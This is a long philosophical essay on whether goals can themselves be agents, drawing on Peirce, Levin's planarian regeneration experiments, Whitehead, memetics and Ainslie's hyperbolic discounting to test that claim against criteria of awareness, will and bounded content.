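# Whether goals are agents: awareness, will and bounded content as tests of agency

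## Goals, agents and the question between them

A goal is something that a person, an animal or a machine works towards. An agent, in the broad definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, is "a being with the capacity to act". In most theories, agents have goals, and the goals help to explain what the agents do. A few writers instead treat the goal itself as an agent that looks for bodies, minds or machines to carry it out. On this view, a person who gives forty years to a cause is less the owner of the goal than its current vehicle. It is hard to tell exactly what the two sides disagree about, because "goal" and "agent" each have several meanings, and a claim that is plainly false on one pair of meanings can look reasonable on another.

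### What the word "goal" covers

The goal of a wall thermostat set to 20 °C and wired to a boiler can be described as the room being at 20 °C. This is a *goal content*, a condition that outcomes meet or fail to meet. A room at 17 °C, for example, fails to meet it. Philosophers often describe human desires in the same way. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the standard view that satisfying a desire that p requires only that p come true, no matter how. Similarly, if the boiler is off and June sunshine warms the room to 20 °C, the room still meets the goal content. Critics of the standard view object that a desire may call for satisfaction in a specific way.

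Another answer is that the goal is something inside the thermostat that the switching depends on, such as the angle of a dial or a number in a memory chip. In this report, the *goal state* is whatever inside a system encodes the content and steers the system by it. The system that holds the goal and acts on it, here the thermostat, is the *carrier*. Computer scientists often use "goal state" differently, to mean the desired outcome itself. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, a reference page on an internet forum about rationality and AI, describes both the goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve and the agent's internal representation of that state, which the agent compares with its representation of how things are now.

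The thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. This is *pursuit*, the activity that the goal state drives.

Content, state and pursuit are easy to separate. When a room stays above 20 °C for weeks in a hot July, a thermostat that can only heat keeps its setting without pursuing it. People also often want things without trying to get them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is not willing to go shopping. For this reason, many philosophers identify a desire with a disposition to act, which may go unexercised, rather than with the action itself. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, adds goals that nobody can pursue, such as having a sunny day, where one can only wait and hope.

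Conversely, a system's behaviour can reliably tend toward an outcome that nothing inside the system encodes. Some simple learning programs map each situation directly to an action, yet repeatedly bring their surroundings to the same end. The LessWrong page classes this as implicit goal-directedness. Castelfranchi would not call such a result a "goal". He reserves that word for a representation that regulates behaviour from within, and speaks of a mere "function" when an effect of some behaviour reinforces or selects that behaviour without anyone having represented the effect. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses a broader notion of goal-directedness, in which even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed because a larger field surrounds it and directs its movement, although the rock is clearly not an agent.

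A faulty thermostat shows why it helps to distinguish the terms. Suppose the sensor reads two degrees too high. The tenant wants the room at 20 °C and the dial is set to 20 °C, but the device holds the room at 18 °C. The tenant's goal content is still that the room be at 20 °C. It is less clear what the device's own state encodes, because one could read the content off the dial's label, which gives 20 °C, or off the room temperature at which the boiler stops, which is 18 °C.

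Published definitions tend to cover only one of these things. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) defines a goal as "something desired", which is a content. *Relation GOAL*, an entry in a formal vocabulary from the Laboratory for Applied Ontology, defines a goal as "a cognitive attitude of some agent" towards a state of affairs, which is much closer to a goal state. The entry treats this as a relation with two places, and only an agent can fill the first, so anyone who adopts the vocabulary has more or less ruled out free-standing goals before looking at any cases. Christian List and Philip Pettit, two philosophers of group agency, avoid the ambiguity by treating a motivation as a pair, an attitude and its object, as a note in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) points out.

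The thermostat has one content and one carrier, while a cathedral that takes a hundred and fifty years to build has one content and hundreds of carriers. The content is that a finished cathedral stand on this site. The first master mason dies with the choir half roofed, and his successor forms his own intention from the drawings, the templates, the contract and the bishop's demands. The successor and the mason after him also die before the spire is built. Their goal states are gone, but the content is the same as it was at the start, or nearly the same. If the third mason adds a second tower, whether he is still pursuing the old content depends on how finely one describes it.

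The successor can have the goal of building a cathedral without ever having desired one. Castelfranchi insists that not all goals are desires, since duties and orders are goals too, and people adopt them from someone else. The working definition in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) allows any goal for any agent, but stronger definitions require the goal to be intrinsic to the agent in some way, for example by being in the agent's own interest. The drawings raise a different difficulty, because they encode the goal's content but steer nothing until somebody reads them. They are therefore not a goal state by themselves, though they may be part of one if the whole building project, including its clergy and paymasters, counts as a single carrier.

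One can tell this history as a line of builders handing down a goal, or as a goal making its way through a line of builders. The dates, deaths and stones are the same in both versions.

### Two accounts of an agent

On the belief-desire account, an agent is a system that acts on what it wants and what it takes to be true. Donald Davidson laid the groundwork for its modern form in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as the standard theory. A mason wants the tower to stand, believes that it will sink without deeper foundations, and digs. His desire and belief make the digging reasonable from his point of view, but they must also cause it in the right way. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hand slips. Although he has the relevant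 desire and belief, and his hand moves, the slip is not an action. Many philosophers now follow Michael Bratman in treating intentions as a separate kind of state, since desires and beliefs alone seem unable to account for long-term planning. The account is not restricted to individual humans. List and Pettit hold that a group agent also needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate, and a capacity to process both and act on them.

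The feedback account began with machines. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the narrowing of a gap between the present state of affairs and another one. He and Bigelow developed the idea in a short essay with the physiologist Rosenblueth. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour teleological when its own error controls it, the error being the difference between the system's current state and the final state that counts as its purpose. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the error is three degrees; the boiler fires until the error reaches zero. A torpedo that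 homes on its target has a purpose of its own in this sense, but a clock does not, because it approaches no final condition. The torpedo's present error steers it, so the account doesn't need a cause that comes later than its effect, the idea that had given teleology a bad name. The essay defines purpose but doesn't discuss agents. Later writers extended the account to them, among them Tomasello (2025), who argues in *Agency and Intentionality* that some organisms are psychological agents, by which he means feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the situation at hand and check how the action is going.

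The accounts overlap a good deal. A person who acts on beliefs and desires also corrects course while acting, and Rosenblueth and colleagues meant their analysis to cover people. They observe that someone lifting a glass of water chooses the purpose, not the muscle movements. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, moves the glass towards his mouth in wider and wider swings until the water spills, much as a badly damped machine overshoots its target. The accounts differ on whether feedback is enough for agency. A thermostat has feedback in its simplest form, but it is less clear that it has anything like a belief, unless one adopts what Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Tomasello's version of the feedback account also seems to require a choice of means, which a thermostat with a single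 switch lacks.

### Two questions and three tests

The dispute over goals and agents is about whether a goal can itself be an agent and whether an agent's goals must be agents.

The questions of whether some goals are agents and whether every agent's goals must be agents sound alike, so an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the other. If the cathedral project did turn out to act on its own account, some goals would be agents, but nothing would follow about the setting on the thermostat. If every agent's goals had to be agents, however, a single agent with a single goal would be enough to show that some goals are agents. The claim about all goals is also much easier to refute, because one clear case of an agent with an inert goal would disprove it without affecting the claim about some goals.

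Another confusion comes from asking where goals originate. *Agency* (2024), a psychology article, describes action as the work of nested control systems in which higher modules determine the setpoints of lower ones. It applies the term "volitional agents" to the upper levels and to the larger system that contains them. A goal may therefore come from an agent and still be only a number, like the 20 °C a tenant sets on a thermostat.

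The claim that a goal can be an agent is also incomplete unless it is clear whether "goal" means the content, the state or the pursuit. David Velleman argued in 1992 that some mental attitude must play the role of the agent, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do not. Both were discussing goal states. The claim that the content "a finished cathedral stands on this site" acted on a succession of masons is a different one and would need different evidence.

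To judge any of these claims, we need some idea of what an agent must be able to do. Three requirements recur across literatures that are otherwise mostly unrelated.

- The *awareness test* requires that an agent register its situation and act differently because of it. A demand of this kind appears in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), where an AI system without "state awareness" that persists between interactions does not qualify as an agent.
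- The *will test* requires that an agent settle on an end and hold to it, or be able to give it up. It descends from philosophical work on volition and intention, and the psychologists' definition in *Agency*, "action aimed at goals selected by an agent", has something of it.
- The *bounded-content test* requires that an agent's goal rule some outcomes out and have a limited scope. Rosenblueth and colleagues rely on the first half of this when they deny the clock a purpose because its movement has no specific final condition.

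The choice of account or test makes little practical difference for an adult human, who has beliefs and desires, corrects her course, notices things, makes decisions and wants something in particular, and so counts as an agent on all of them. The accounts and tests disagree about other cases. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a minimal notion of agency in 2009 that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, includes bacteria because they maintain themselves by metabolism, and excludes artificial systems because they do not. Someone who ascribes mental states wherever doing so predicts behaviour has no obvious reason to exclude artificial systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) borrows from Dennett the examples of a rock rolling down a hill and a thermostat in a room, and asks in what sense, and how far, either has agency. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*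 (2025), the conditions for agency current among AI researchers are "significantly looser" than those for human agency. One person who says "this system has a goal" can therefore mean that it stores a number, while another means that it has a settled intention. A listener who mistakes the first meaning for the second will expect foresight and persistence that the system may not have.

The choice also affects how one would stop a goal. Turning the dial to 15 ends the thermostat's pursuit of 20 °C. Dismissing the master mason does not end the goal of building the cathedral, because its content has other carriers and the bishop can hire again. If that goal were itself an agent, one would expect the loss of a mason to set off a response that belongs to the goal, not merely to the bishop, and that changes with the obstacle.

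## The view that goals are patterns seeking bodies

In 1902 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described people who believed that the idea of right and wrong was the greatest power on earth and could recruit its own supporters. An opponent might say that the idea has power only because powerful men happen to back it, and that they could have backed tulip-fancying or freemasonry instead. In Peirce's manuscript, shown in facsimile on the transcription site FromThePage, the believers reply that "it is the idea which will create its defenders". They would presumably say that the cathedral's plan produces masons, and will produce others when these die.

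Peirce attributes that sentence to the believers and asks the reader only to admit that their position makes sense. Three leaves later, also on FromThePage, he makes a weaker but more general claim in his own voice, that every idea has at least some power to bring about physical and mental results. He offers no argument for this, writing that the evidence stares us in the face every hour of our lives and that a reader who misses it has to look at the world with new eyes. This is unlikely to persuade someone who has already looked and seen only people who have ideas.

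Peirce's theory of causes makes the claim easier to understand. In *efficient causation*, one particular situation compels the next. *Final causation* determines only the general kind of result, not how it comes about. His example, in the FromThePage transcription, is a man shooting at an eagle in flight. The man aims a little ahead of the bird because he wants to hit it, but once he has fired, the bullet will not change course if the eagle swerves. The man's purpose is a familiar kind of final cause, but Peirce thinks it is a mistake to assume that every final cause is a purpose.

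This leads Peirce to an odd view of minds. In a passage on FromThePage, he calls it preposterous to imagine that an idea has to inhere in a soul, because "it is the soul that belongs to the idea". The soul gives the idea its opportunity, as cellulose does for the beauty of a rose. Another draft from the same year, FromThePage's *MS 426 (1902)*, calls the individual intellect a mere vehicle. As evidence, Peirce observes that most great conceptions have emerged in different places at the same time, which would be strange if they were personal creations.

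The same draft contains a more ordinary explanation. Peirce says that the only source of an idea is the form of circumstance in which it lay latent, and that anyone who studied the circumstance would draw the idea from it. Two astronomers can then arrive at the same idea because they study the same orbit, without the idea seeking out either of them.

Peirce also limits the claim, saying that law without force would be a court without a sheriff. In the leaves that follow on FromThePage, he calls final causation "helpless" without efficient causation. A whole may require its parts, but they will not come together unless something pushes them. He doubts that anyone can conceive of an idea with no physical effects, since an idea heard in conversation has already shaken the air and one read in a newspaper has already set a printing press going. He holds that ideas organise things, and so make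 them able to produce results, but do not create matter. A man is like a wave, because matter passes in and out of him while the form continues. Someone who took a corpse apart and hung the nerves, bones and vessels in a cabinet, each in its proper place, would have the parts but not a man.

In Peirce's account, ideas shape what happens through whatever bodies they already have. He doesn't describe an idea without a body choosing one from those available.

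### Rebuilding a worm

The biologist Michael Levin has tried to study a view of this kind experimentally. He observes that cells reach the same anatomy by different routes, and that experimenters can change that anatomy without changing the genes. He concludes that patterns explain part of what bodies become, and suggests that some of these patterns are agents. His claims about patterns are conjectures based on the experimental findings about cells.

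A planarian flatworm can regrow its whole body from a tiny slice. *Counting with Cilia*, a paper on cognition in very simple organisms, argues that DNA cannot supply such a worm with a fixed sequence of movements. It describes development as a process of reducing error, in which cells keep working until the anatomy is right, as a thermostat keeps the boiler on until the room is warm enough. Levin's laboratory has altered tadpoles during development and observed that they can still reach the correct form, so different starting points can lead to the same end. The claim that the tissue stores this end and measures its distance from it is an interpretation, but experiments with two-headed worms give it some support.

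These experiments interfere with the electrical signals that pass between neighbouring cells through tiny channels called gap junctions. Oviedo and colleagues used a drug to block these channels for a limited time in the planarian *Dugesia japonica*, and worms regrew with a head at both ends. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, two heads grew back. The same happened after later cuts, long after the drug had left the tissues.

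*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes this result alongside several others. Beane and colleagues produced two-headed worms in a different way, by reducing the voltage across the cell membranes with ivermectin, which opens chloride channels, and enough chloride in the water. When they raised the voltage instead, with a drug that inhibits an ion pump, the worms grew no head at all. Drugs that disturb serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine signalling can produce either two-headed or headless worms. The second head is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of one particular chemical. *Counting with Cilia* also lists worms with four heads.

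In a related experiment, reported in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers decapitated another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, and treated it briefly with octanol, which blocks gap junctions. Some of the new heads resembled those of other species: *Schmidtea mediterranea*, *Dugesia japonica* or *Polycelis felina*. Which species a head resembled was random. The researchers confirmed the resemblance by measuring the heads' shapes, and found that the shape of the brain and the distribution of stem cells had also changed. The worms' genomes were normal throughout.

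The re-cutting of the two-headed worms matters most for the argument. When a piece from the middle of a two-headed worm and one from the middle of an ordinary worm are both put in clean water, the first grows two heads and the second grows one. Their genes are the same and neither is in contact with the drug, so something else in the tissue must differ. It persists, affects what the cells build and changes when an experimenter interferes with it, so it has a good claim to be a goal state in the worm. *Counting with Cilia* places it in the bioelectrical activity of the cells. Genes are still necessary because they encode the proteins that make up the channels and pumps.

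In a blog post, Johannes Jaeger accused Levin of exaggerating the importance of bioelectric fields in development and even more in evolution, according to the philosopher Matthew Segall's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (Footnotes2Plato, 2024). If Jaeger is right, the worm may store its target partly or mainly in some other way, perhaps chemically. That would be a serious correction to the biology, but it would make little difference to whether the target is an agent, because the same question would arise about a chemical store.

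The vocabulary raises a separate difficulty. *Basal cognition* is the study of cognition in organisms with a simple nervous system or none, and its researchers borrow organisms that other fields already use. Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, argues that they begin with "sketches", which are incomplete and possibly arbitrary mappings from features of the organism to features of a mind or brain. His cases include one from developmental systems and one from plant research, in which researchers compared the transport of a growth hormone in root tips with the transport of neurotransmitters and spoke of "plant synapses", to considerable scepticism. He thinks sketches are useful because they guide research before anyone has worked out a full mapping, but they cannot yet support the inferences that a full mapping would. "Memory" and "goal" may be reasonable words for what a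 planarian stores, but it doesn't follow that what it stores has the other properties of human memories and goals.

### From targets to patterns

If cells work towards a target, one can ask where the target came from. Levin, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Evolved, Engineered, and Hybrid Systems*, looks for an answer beyond genes and environment. He proposes a structured space of forms and behaviours, which one might call Platonic, after Plato's view that the forms of things exist independently of the things. *Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2025) develops the proposal and extends it to minds. "Ingression" is Whitehead's word for the entry of a form into something actual, and Levin applies it to patterns that enter cells, animals and machines. In the abstract, he accurately describes the work as a sketch of a framework and a plan for research.

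Levin looks beyond genes and environment mainly because of what he calls "free lunches", cases of order that engineering effort, natural selection and learning all seem unable to explain. *A Dialogue with Michael Levin* (footnotes2plato) gives Segall's summary of a conversation in which Levin said that free lunches range from static shapes to ways of behaving. They include the developmental stages of xenobots, small moving bodies that researchers make from frog cells. Levin suspects that free lunches may be the main driver of evolution.

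Levin supports the idea with a thought experiment about mathematics. Many people can imagine that the speed of light was different in the distant past, but hardly anyone can make sense of the digits of the number *e* having once been different. People therefore seem to treat mathematical structures as more stable than the physical world, and as something humans did not simply make up. If such structures help determine what matter can do, a full explanation of an organism has to mention them.

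A modest version of this view is hard to deny. A builder with 23 square tiles cannot lay them as a complete rectangle, except in a single row, because 23 is prime. The same fact would explain another builder's failure with 23 other square tiles, but it does not act on either builder. Similarly, the mathematics of a network of cells may determine which anatomies the network can settle into without acting to bring any of them about.

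The octanol experiments fit the modest reading well. Octanol contains no plan of a *Dugesia* head, so the drug alone cannot explain why such a head appeared. The researchers therefore built a computer model of cells and physical forces during regeneration, and it reproduced the changes of shape quantitatively. Levin could reply that the model works only because certain mathematical facts hold, and that these facts are the patterns he means. That reply is reasonable, but it gives the patterns no more of a role than the number 23 has in the tiling.

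The worms give less support to a stronger reading, on which the pattern exerts some pressure of its own. The two-headed target has an ordinary cause, a drug that blocked the worm's gap junctions. Levin, who describes physical systems as "pointers" to patterns in the Platonic space, can say that the drug moved the pointer and the worm then drew on a different pattern. A critic can say that the drug only changed a physical state of the tissue, and the worms would look the same either way.

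### Thoughts that have thinkers

The suggestion that patterns can be agents goes furthest in Levin's remarks on consciousness. In his newsletter post *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he supposes that consciousness is the view from the Platonic space into the physical world. He writes that "we are the patterns", rather than bodies that patterns influence. On this view, parents and engineers build bodies through which minds can enter the world, but they don't make the minds. Closer to Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* quotes him as calling the body "a material scratchpad" for the patterns. Levin's *Against Mind Blindness* lists patterns that no physical thing embodies among the things his group works on, alongside AI systems and synthetic organisms.

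In the conversation that footnotes2plato summarises, Levin described organisms as ecosystems of patterns, ranging from fleeting thoughts to fragments of personality to whole selves, each with some degree of agency. Elsewhere he compares agents by the size of the goals they can pursue, which he calls their "cognitive light cone". By this measure, a thought or a memory would still be an agent, though a small one.

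In *Thoughts and thinkers*, Levin and the physicist Chris Fields make a more technical argument for treating thoughts this way (Fields and Levin, 2025). They use information theory to argue that "objects" and "processes" are interchangeable at every scale of biology. They also treat forming a body as constructing a memory, so a worm's second head and a person's recollection of a childhood street are examples of the same phenomenon. We normally think of a thinker as a lasting object and of thoughts as something that happens in it, but a recollection may last for seventy years while the brain that holds it replaces much of its material and changes many of its connections. Over that period, one could just as well call the recollection the lasting object and the brain a process that it passes through.

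This interchangeability supports the view less than it may seem to. If the two descriptions are equally good, calling the brain the agent and the recollection its content is as good as the reverse, and it would take a further argument to favour the recollection. Published comments on Fields and Levin's paper include *Balancing objects and processes* (2025), which praises the attempt to overcome the old dichotomy but argues for pluralism in biology. A pluralist can use whichever description suits the problem without concluding that thoughts are agents.

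Persistent pain is a useful test of this idea. Suppose a woman's back injury heals but the pain remains. She moves stiffly to avoid it, which strains her muscles and causes more pain, so she keeps moving stiffly. This loop is enough to explain why the pain lasts. Someone who shares Levin's picture might call the self-maintaining pattern a small agent with her body as its medium. But loops that do not sustain themselves disappear, so the ones a doctor sees years later are bound to be persistent, whether or not they are trying to persist.

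There would be more reason to call the pain an agent if it responded to treatment the way a person responds to an obstacle. Suppose a physiotherapist taught the patient to move freely, and the pain then shifted to whichever muscle would make her stiffen again, and kept doing so each time the therapist treated it. It would be hard to describe such a pain without mentioning what it was for. Even so, one would first want to rule out that her nervous system was causing these shifts, for instance by becoming more sensitive in general.

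### Steering tissue and doing something

The same standard applies to the worms. When the researchers changed the state of the tissue, later cuts produced a different body. Because this was an intervention, it is good evidence that the stored target is a cause. A thermostat dial is a cause in the same sense. Turning it from 20 to 15 lets the room cool, but the number 15 does not cool the room. The room cools because the boiler stops firing, and the boiler stops because of how the device uses its setting.

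When a two-headed worm loses one of its heads, its cells divide, move and specialise until the head has regrown. The bioelectric state influences what the cells do. Its content, a body with a head at each end, is a condition that the finished worm meets or fails to meet. This account explains the regrowth without the content performing any task. The experiments therefore support the claim that a stored target steers tissue, but they do not show whether the target acts.

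Other experiments might come closer. Suppose a biologist tries to erase the two-headed state by altering the ion pumps, and the state returns through the gap junctions. When she blocks the gap junctions, it returns through the pumps. The state would then be more than a setting that cells follow, because something would be protecting it in ways that depended on the threat. It would still be unclear whether the state was protecting itself or the worm was protecting the state, as a mammal protects its body temperature.

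The claim that patterns *seek* bodies needs even more support. If they do, a pattern should sometimes reach a new body without help. In the experiments with *Dugesia*, the two-headed form reached new worms when a researcher either induced it with a drug or cut up a worm that already had it. In both cases, the researcher seems to have produced the change, rather than the form finding its own way into a body.

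Levin hopes for measurements that would bear on the stronger claim. According to footnotes2plato, he asks whether the "positive pressure" of patterns on matter could be quantified, and he has papers in preparation on quantifying free lunches. He also suggests that a system might compute in the Platonic space without using the energy that computation requires in physical space, and says preliminary work indicates this may be possible. If other laboratories confirmed such a result, it would be remarkable, and the critic who thinks the drug changed only a physical state would have to explain it. But even a confirmed contribution from outside physical space might be no more agent-like than the fact that 23 is prime.

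### Whitehead's forms

Segall is sympathetic to much of this. In *Ingressing Minds* (Footnotes2Plato, 2025), an essay that borrows the preprint's title, he welcomes Levin's challenge to explanations of life in terms of parts and chemistry alone, but he thinks Levin puts agency in the wrong place. His own view comes from Whitehead, the English mathematician and philosopher who coined Levin's term "ingression".

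Whitehead divides reality into *eternal objects*, which are forms or possibilities, and *actual occasions*, which are events that take up some possibilities and leave others. Footnotes2Plato's *The Essence of Evolution* (2025) describes eternal objects as definite potentials for feeling, and actual occasions as the subjects that feel them. Neither makes sense without the other. The colour red is a possibility, and a moment in which somebody sees a red door makes it actual. Segall (2022), in *Standing Firm in the Flux*, quotes Whitehead's warning that it is "mere phantasy" to give the forms an absolute reality with no implications beyond themselves. The forms are potentials, and potentiality refers to life, motion, hope and intention, which belong to actual things.

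It follows that only actual things can select. A two-headed body and a one-headed body are both possible for a piece of planarian, and the possibilities do not compete for it. What happens in the tissue determines which one develops. Segall adds that if forms were agents in their own right, nothing would distinguish a possibility from an actual thing. Footnotes2Plato's *Contemporary Natural Philosophy Needs a New Theory of Forms* (2025) says more bluntly that Levin's view makes organisms into puppets of a field of forms. Segall still allows that forms can attract, or "lure", an occasion towards one outcome, but what comes of the lure depends on the occasion.

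The objection depends on much of Whitehead's philosophy, including a God who orders the possibilities. A reader who accepts none of it can still accept the simpler point that being possible is not a way of doing something. Segall himself doubts that the possibilities are all fixed in advance. Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Robert Prentner and Timothy Jackson* raises the same doubt by asking whether definite forms are already "out there", ready for evolving systems to take up. If they are not, then before the worm regenerates there may be no finished form that could seek a body.

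Segall asked Levin whether agency lies in the pattern, in whatever feels the pattern, or between the two. By Segall's account, Levin resisted locating it in a single place. He does put agency on the side of the pattern, with the qualification that "we are the patterns". Bodies are themselves hierarchies of nested patterns, from molecular networks and cells up to the whole organism, rather than merely physical things that patterns visit from outside like ghosts. The luring also goes both ways, since patterns attract attention and organisms look for patterns. Levin also doubts that any forms are truly unchanging, and suspects that even mathematical structures may shift over very long times.

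The reply answers the objection that organisms would be puppets of patterns, because it treats the organism as the pattern itself. His doubts about unchanging forms also help, since a form that could never change could hardly respond to anything, and it is difficult to see how it could be an agent. But the reply gives up some of what made the view distinctive. A pattern that already exists as a living body is an actual thing by Whitehead's standards too, and Segall has no reason to deny that it acts. The remaining disagreement is mostly about patterns without bodies, and the reply offers no new evidence about those. Peirce had called such a pattern helpless, where he thought it conceivable at all.

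Being a pattern also differs from having a goal. Suppose Levin is right that a mason is a pattern that has entered a body. The mason may then be an agent because that pattern is one. But the finished cathedral he works towards is a different pattern, and he can give up that goal for a better-paid job and remain who he is. Levin's claim about selves would show that a goal is an agent only if it also applied to the cathedral, and the mason's being a pattern gives no reason to think it does.

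## The view that ideas and motives act for themselves

Someone who doubts that a space of patterns exists can still think that goals act on their own behalf. People copy ideas from one another, and some writers think an idea spreads for its own benefit rather than that of the people who hold it. Others treat conflicting motives within one person, such as wanting to drink and wanting to stay sober, as rivals that plan against each other. Both views rely only on brains, behaviour and copying, so they are easier to check than Levin's.

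### Ideas as replicators

In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) gave the name *meme* to whatever people pass on by imitation, such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a way of building arches. He wanted a second example, besides genes, of a *replicator*, something that makes copies of itself or leads other things to copy it. He conjectured that all life, anywhere, evolves because some replicators survive better than others, and he suggested that human culture already contained a new kind of replicator.

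Dennett (1990), in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, reduces evolution by natural selection to three conditions. There must be a continuing supply of different elements, the elements must be able to produce copies of themselves, and the number of copies must depend on how an element's features interact with its surroundings. The elements need not be alive, represent anything or look ahead, so a goal can meet these conditions. When the people of one town see their neighbours' cathedral and decide to build one too, they have copied a goal, and some versions of that goal will spread more widely than others.

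The further claim that an idea spreads for its own *benefit* means only that more copies of it result. *Memes* (Dennett, 1998) illustrates this with an ant that climbs a stalk of grass because a parasitic fluke has invaded its brain. Flukes of this species need to reach the gut of a sheep to reproduce, and a sheep is more likely to eat an ant at the top of a stalk. The climb does the ant no good. The fluke that steers it gains nothing either, because it dies without offspring while its near-clones elsewhere in the ant go on to breed.

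Dawkins thought that culture might contain similar cases, in which a trait has evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself". A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but Dawkins supposes that marriage might take up time a priest would otherwise spend influencing his flock. Celibate priests could then pass their way of life on to more boys than married priests could, and celibacy could become common even if it neither helped the priests' genes nor made the priests happier.

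In *Gene and Meme*, the psychologist Blackmore (2024) uses the European witch persecutions as a historical case. Courts put an estimated forty to fifty thousand people to death. Hofhuis and Boudry studied who had gained from the mass trials at Trier. They found that the persecutors had not profited, the trials were slow and expensive, and nearly everyone involved suffered. They concluded that beliefs about pacts with the Devil and night flights to sabbats had built up into something that looked designed, although nobody had designed it and nobody gained much from it. In Blackmore's view, memetics differs on this point from other theories of cultural evolution, which treat genes as the ultimate beneficiaries.

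Ruling out human beneficiaries does not by itself explain why the witch trials continued. Part of the explanation may be that a judge who tortured a suspect for the names of other witches would get names, and each name could lead to another trial. If the belief spread this way, the judges, torturers and suspects did everything, and calling the belief the beneficiary only describes the result.

A note that Dawkins added in 1989 gives the clearest account of how an idea could spread without anyone preferring it. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but most people sing "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the *s* and *k* of "sake" carry across a noisy room. A child who does not know the words picks up this version because it is easiest to hear, not because the child prefers it, then sings it at the next refrain and makes it a little louder for the next child. Dawkins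 proposed an experiment in which a few people would start to sing "God saves our gracious Queen" and see whether the change spread. Without such an experiment the explanation is a guess, but it shows what kind of fact would make a phrase a good replicator.

Many critics doubt that ideas are enough like genes for this view to work. Dawkins admitted that his case was weak on the accuracy of copying, since he had altered other biologists' ideas when he passed them on. According to Blackmore, Mary Midgley objected that thought does not divide into separate units, and Stephen Jay Gould held that comparisons between biological and cultural evolution had done more harm than good. Blackmore replies that a meme is by definition whatever people copy, so memes certainly exist, and the only serious question is whether it is useful to think of them as replicators.

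The reply is fair, but if every master mason alters the plan he inherits, it may be impossible to say which goal has survived. It is also unclear whether the replicator is a goal state or a goal content. Dawkins at first approved of the suggestion that a belief exists as a structure in millions of nervous systems. In that case the supposed agent is millions of separate goal states. Blackmore and many other memeticists treat a meme as abstract information, which is closer to a content. But information that nobody reads or remembers, like the cathedral drawings in a locked chest, has no effects.

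The leading defenders claim less than their vocabulary suggests. Dennett describes the meme's-eye view as a perspective from which to compare empirical claims, and says it leaves room for people who invent ideas and spread them deliberately. He compares some memes to farm animals, which their owners value and breed, and others to rats, which thrive although people try to get rid of them. Dawkins wrote in 1989 that he was not sure whether culture had what Darwinian evolution needs. In Time's *The Selfish Meme*, he denies having retreated from a grand theory of memes, saying that his original aims were more modest than some of his followers would have liked.

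### Motives as rivals

In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, the psychiatrist Ainslie (2003) discusses people who make a plan, act against it and then regret doing so. Standard economic theory has trouble explaining this behaviour because it assumes *exponential discounting*, in which a delayed reward loses a constant proportion of its remaining value with each extra day of delay. Two rewards then keep the same relative value as they come closer, so the passage of time alone gives people no reason to switch from one to the other. But experiments with animals and people have repeatedly found *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and slowly after that.

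A common formula for this is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of a reward, A is its amount, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the chooser is. If k is 1 per day, a reward of 50 in one day has a present value of 50/2, or 25, and a reward of 100 in four days has a present value of 100/5, or 20, so the chooser prefers the smaller reward. Ten days earlier, the delays were 11 and 14 days and the present values were about 4.2 and 6.7, so the chooser preferred the larger reward.

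| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100, three days later |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 |

The two values are equal two days before the smaller reward is due, and the preference reverses at that point. Neither reward has changed, and the chooser has learned nothing new. If each day of delay instead removed a fifth of a reward's remaining value, the larger reward would be worth 2.4% more than the smaller on all these dates.

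*Breakdown of Will*, a review of Ainslie's book of that name, describes a man called Cheever who often makes plans in the morning that he frustrates in the afternoon. He wants to be productive in the evening, but for part of the afternoon he prefers to drink. Ainslie treats such preferences as rival *interests*, where an interest is roughly a set of behaviours that a particular kind of reward keeps going. Each interest is dominant only for a time, so Ainslie concludes that the option that is dominant now must include some way to forestall incompatible options that are likely to become dominant later. If Cheever's plan to work consists only of wanting to work, it will last until the afternoon. It has a better chance if it includes pouring the whisky down the sink. Likewise, Cheever will drink more often if he has got into the habit of keeping a second bottle or a good excuse.

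This means that more freedom can make a person worse off. Ainslie mentions people who take drugs that spoil their appetite, hand their money to a manager or join a group that will put pressure on them. They each remove an option in advance because they expect they would otherwise choose it later.

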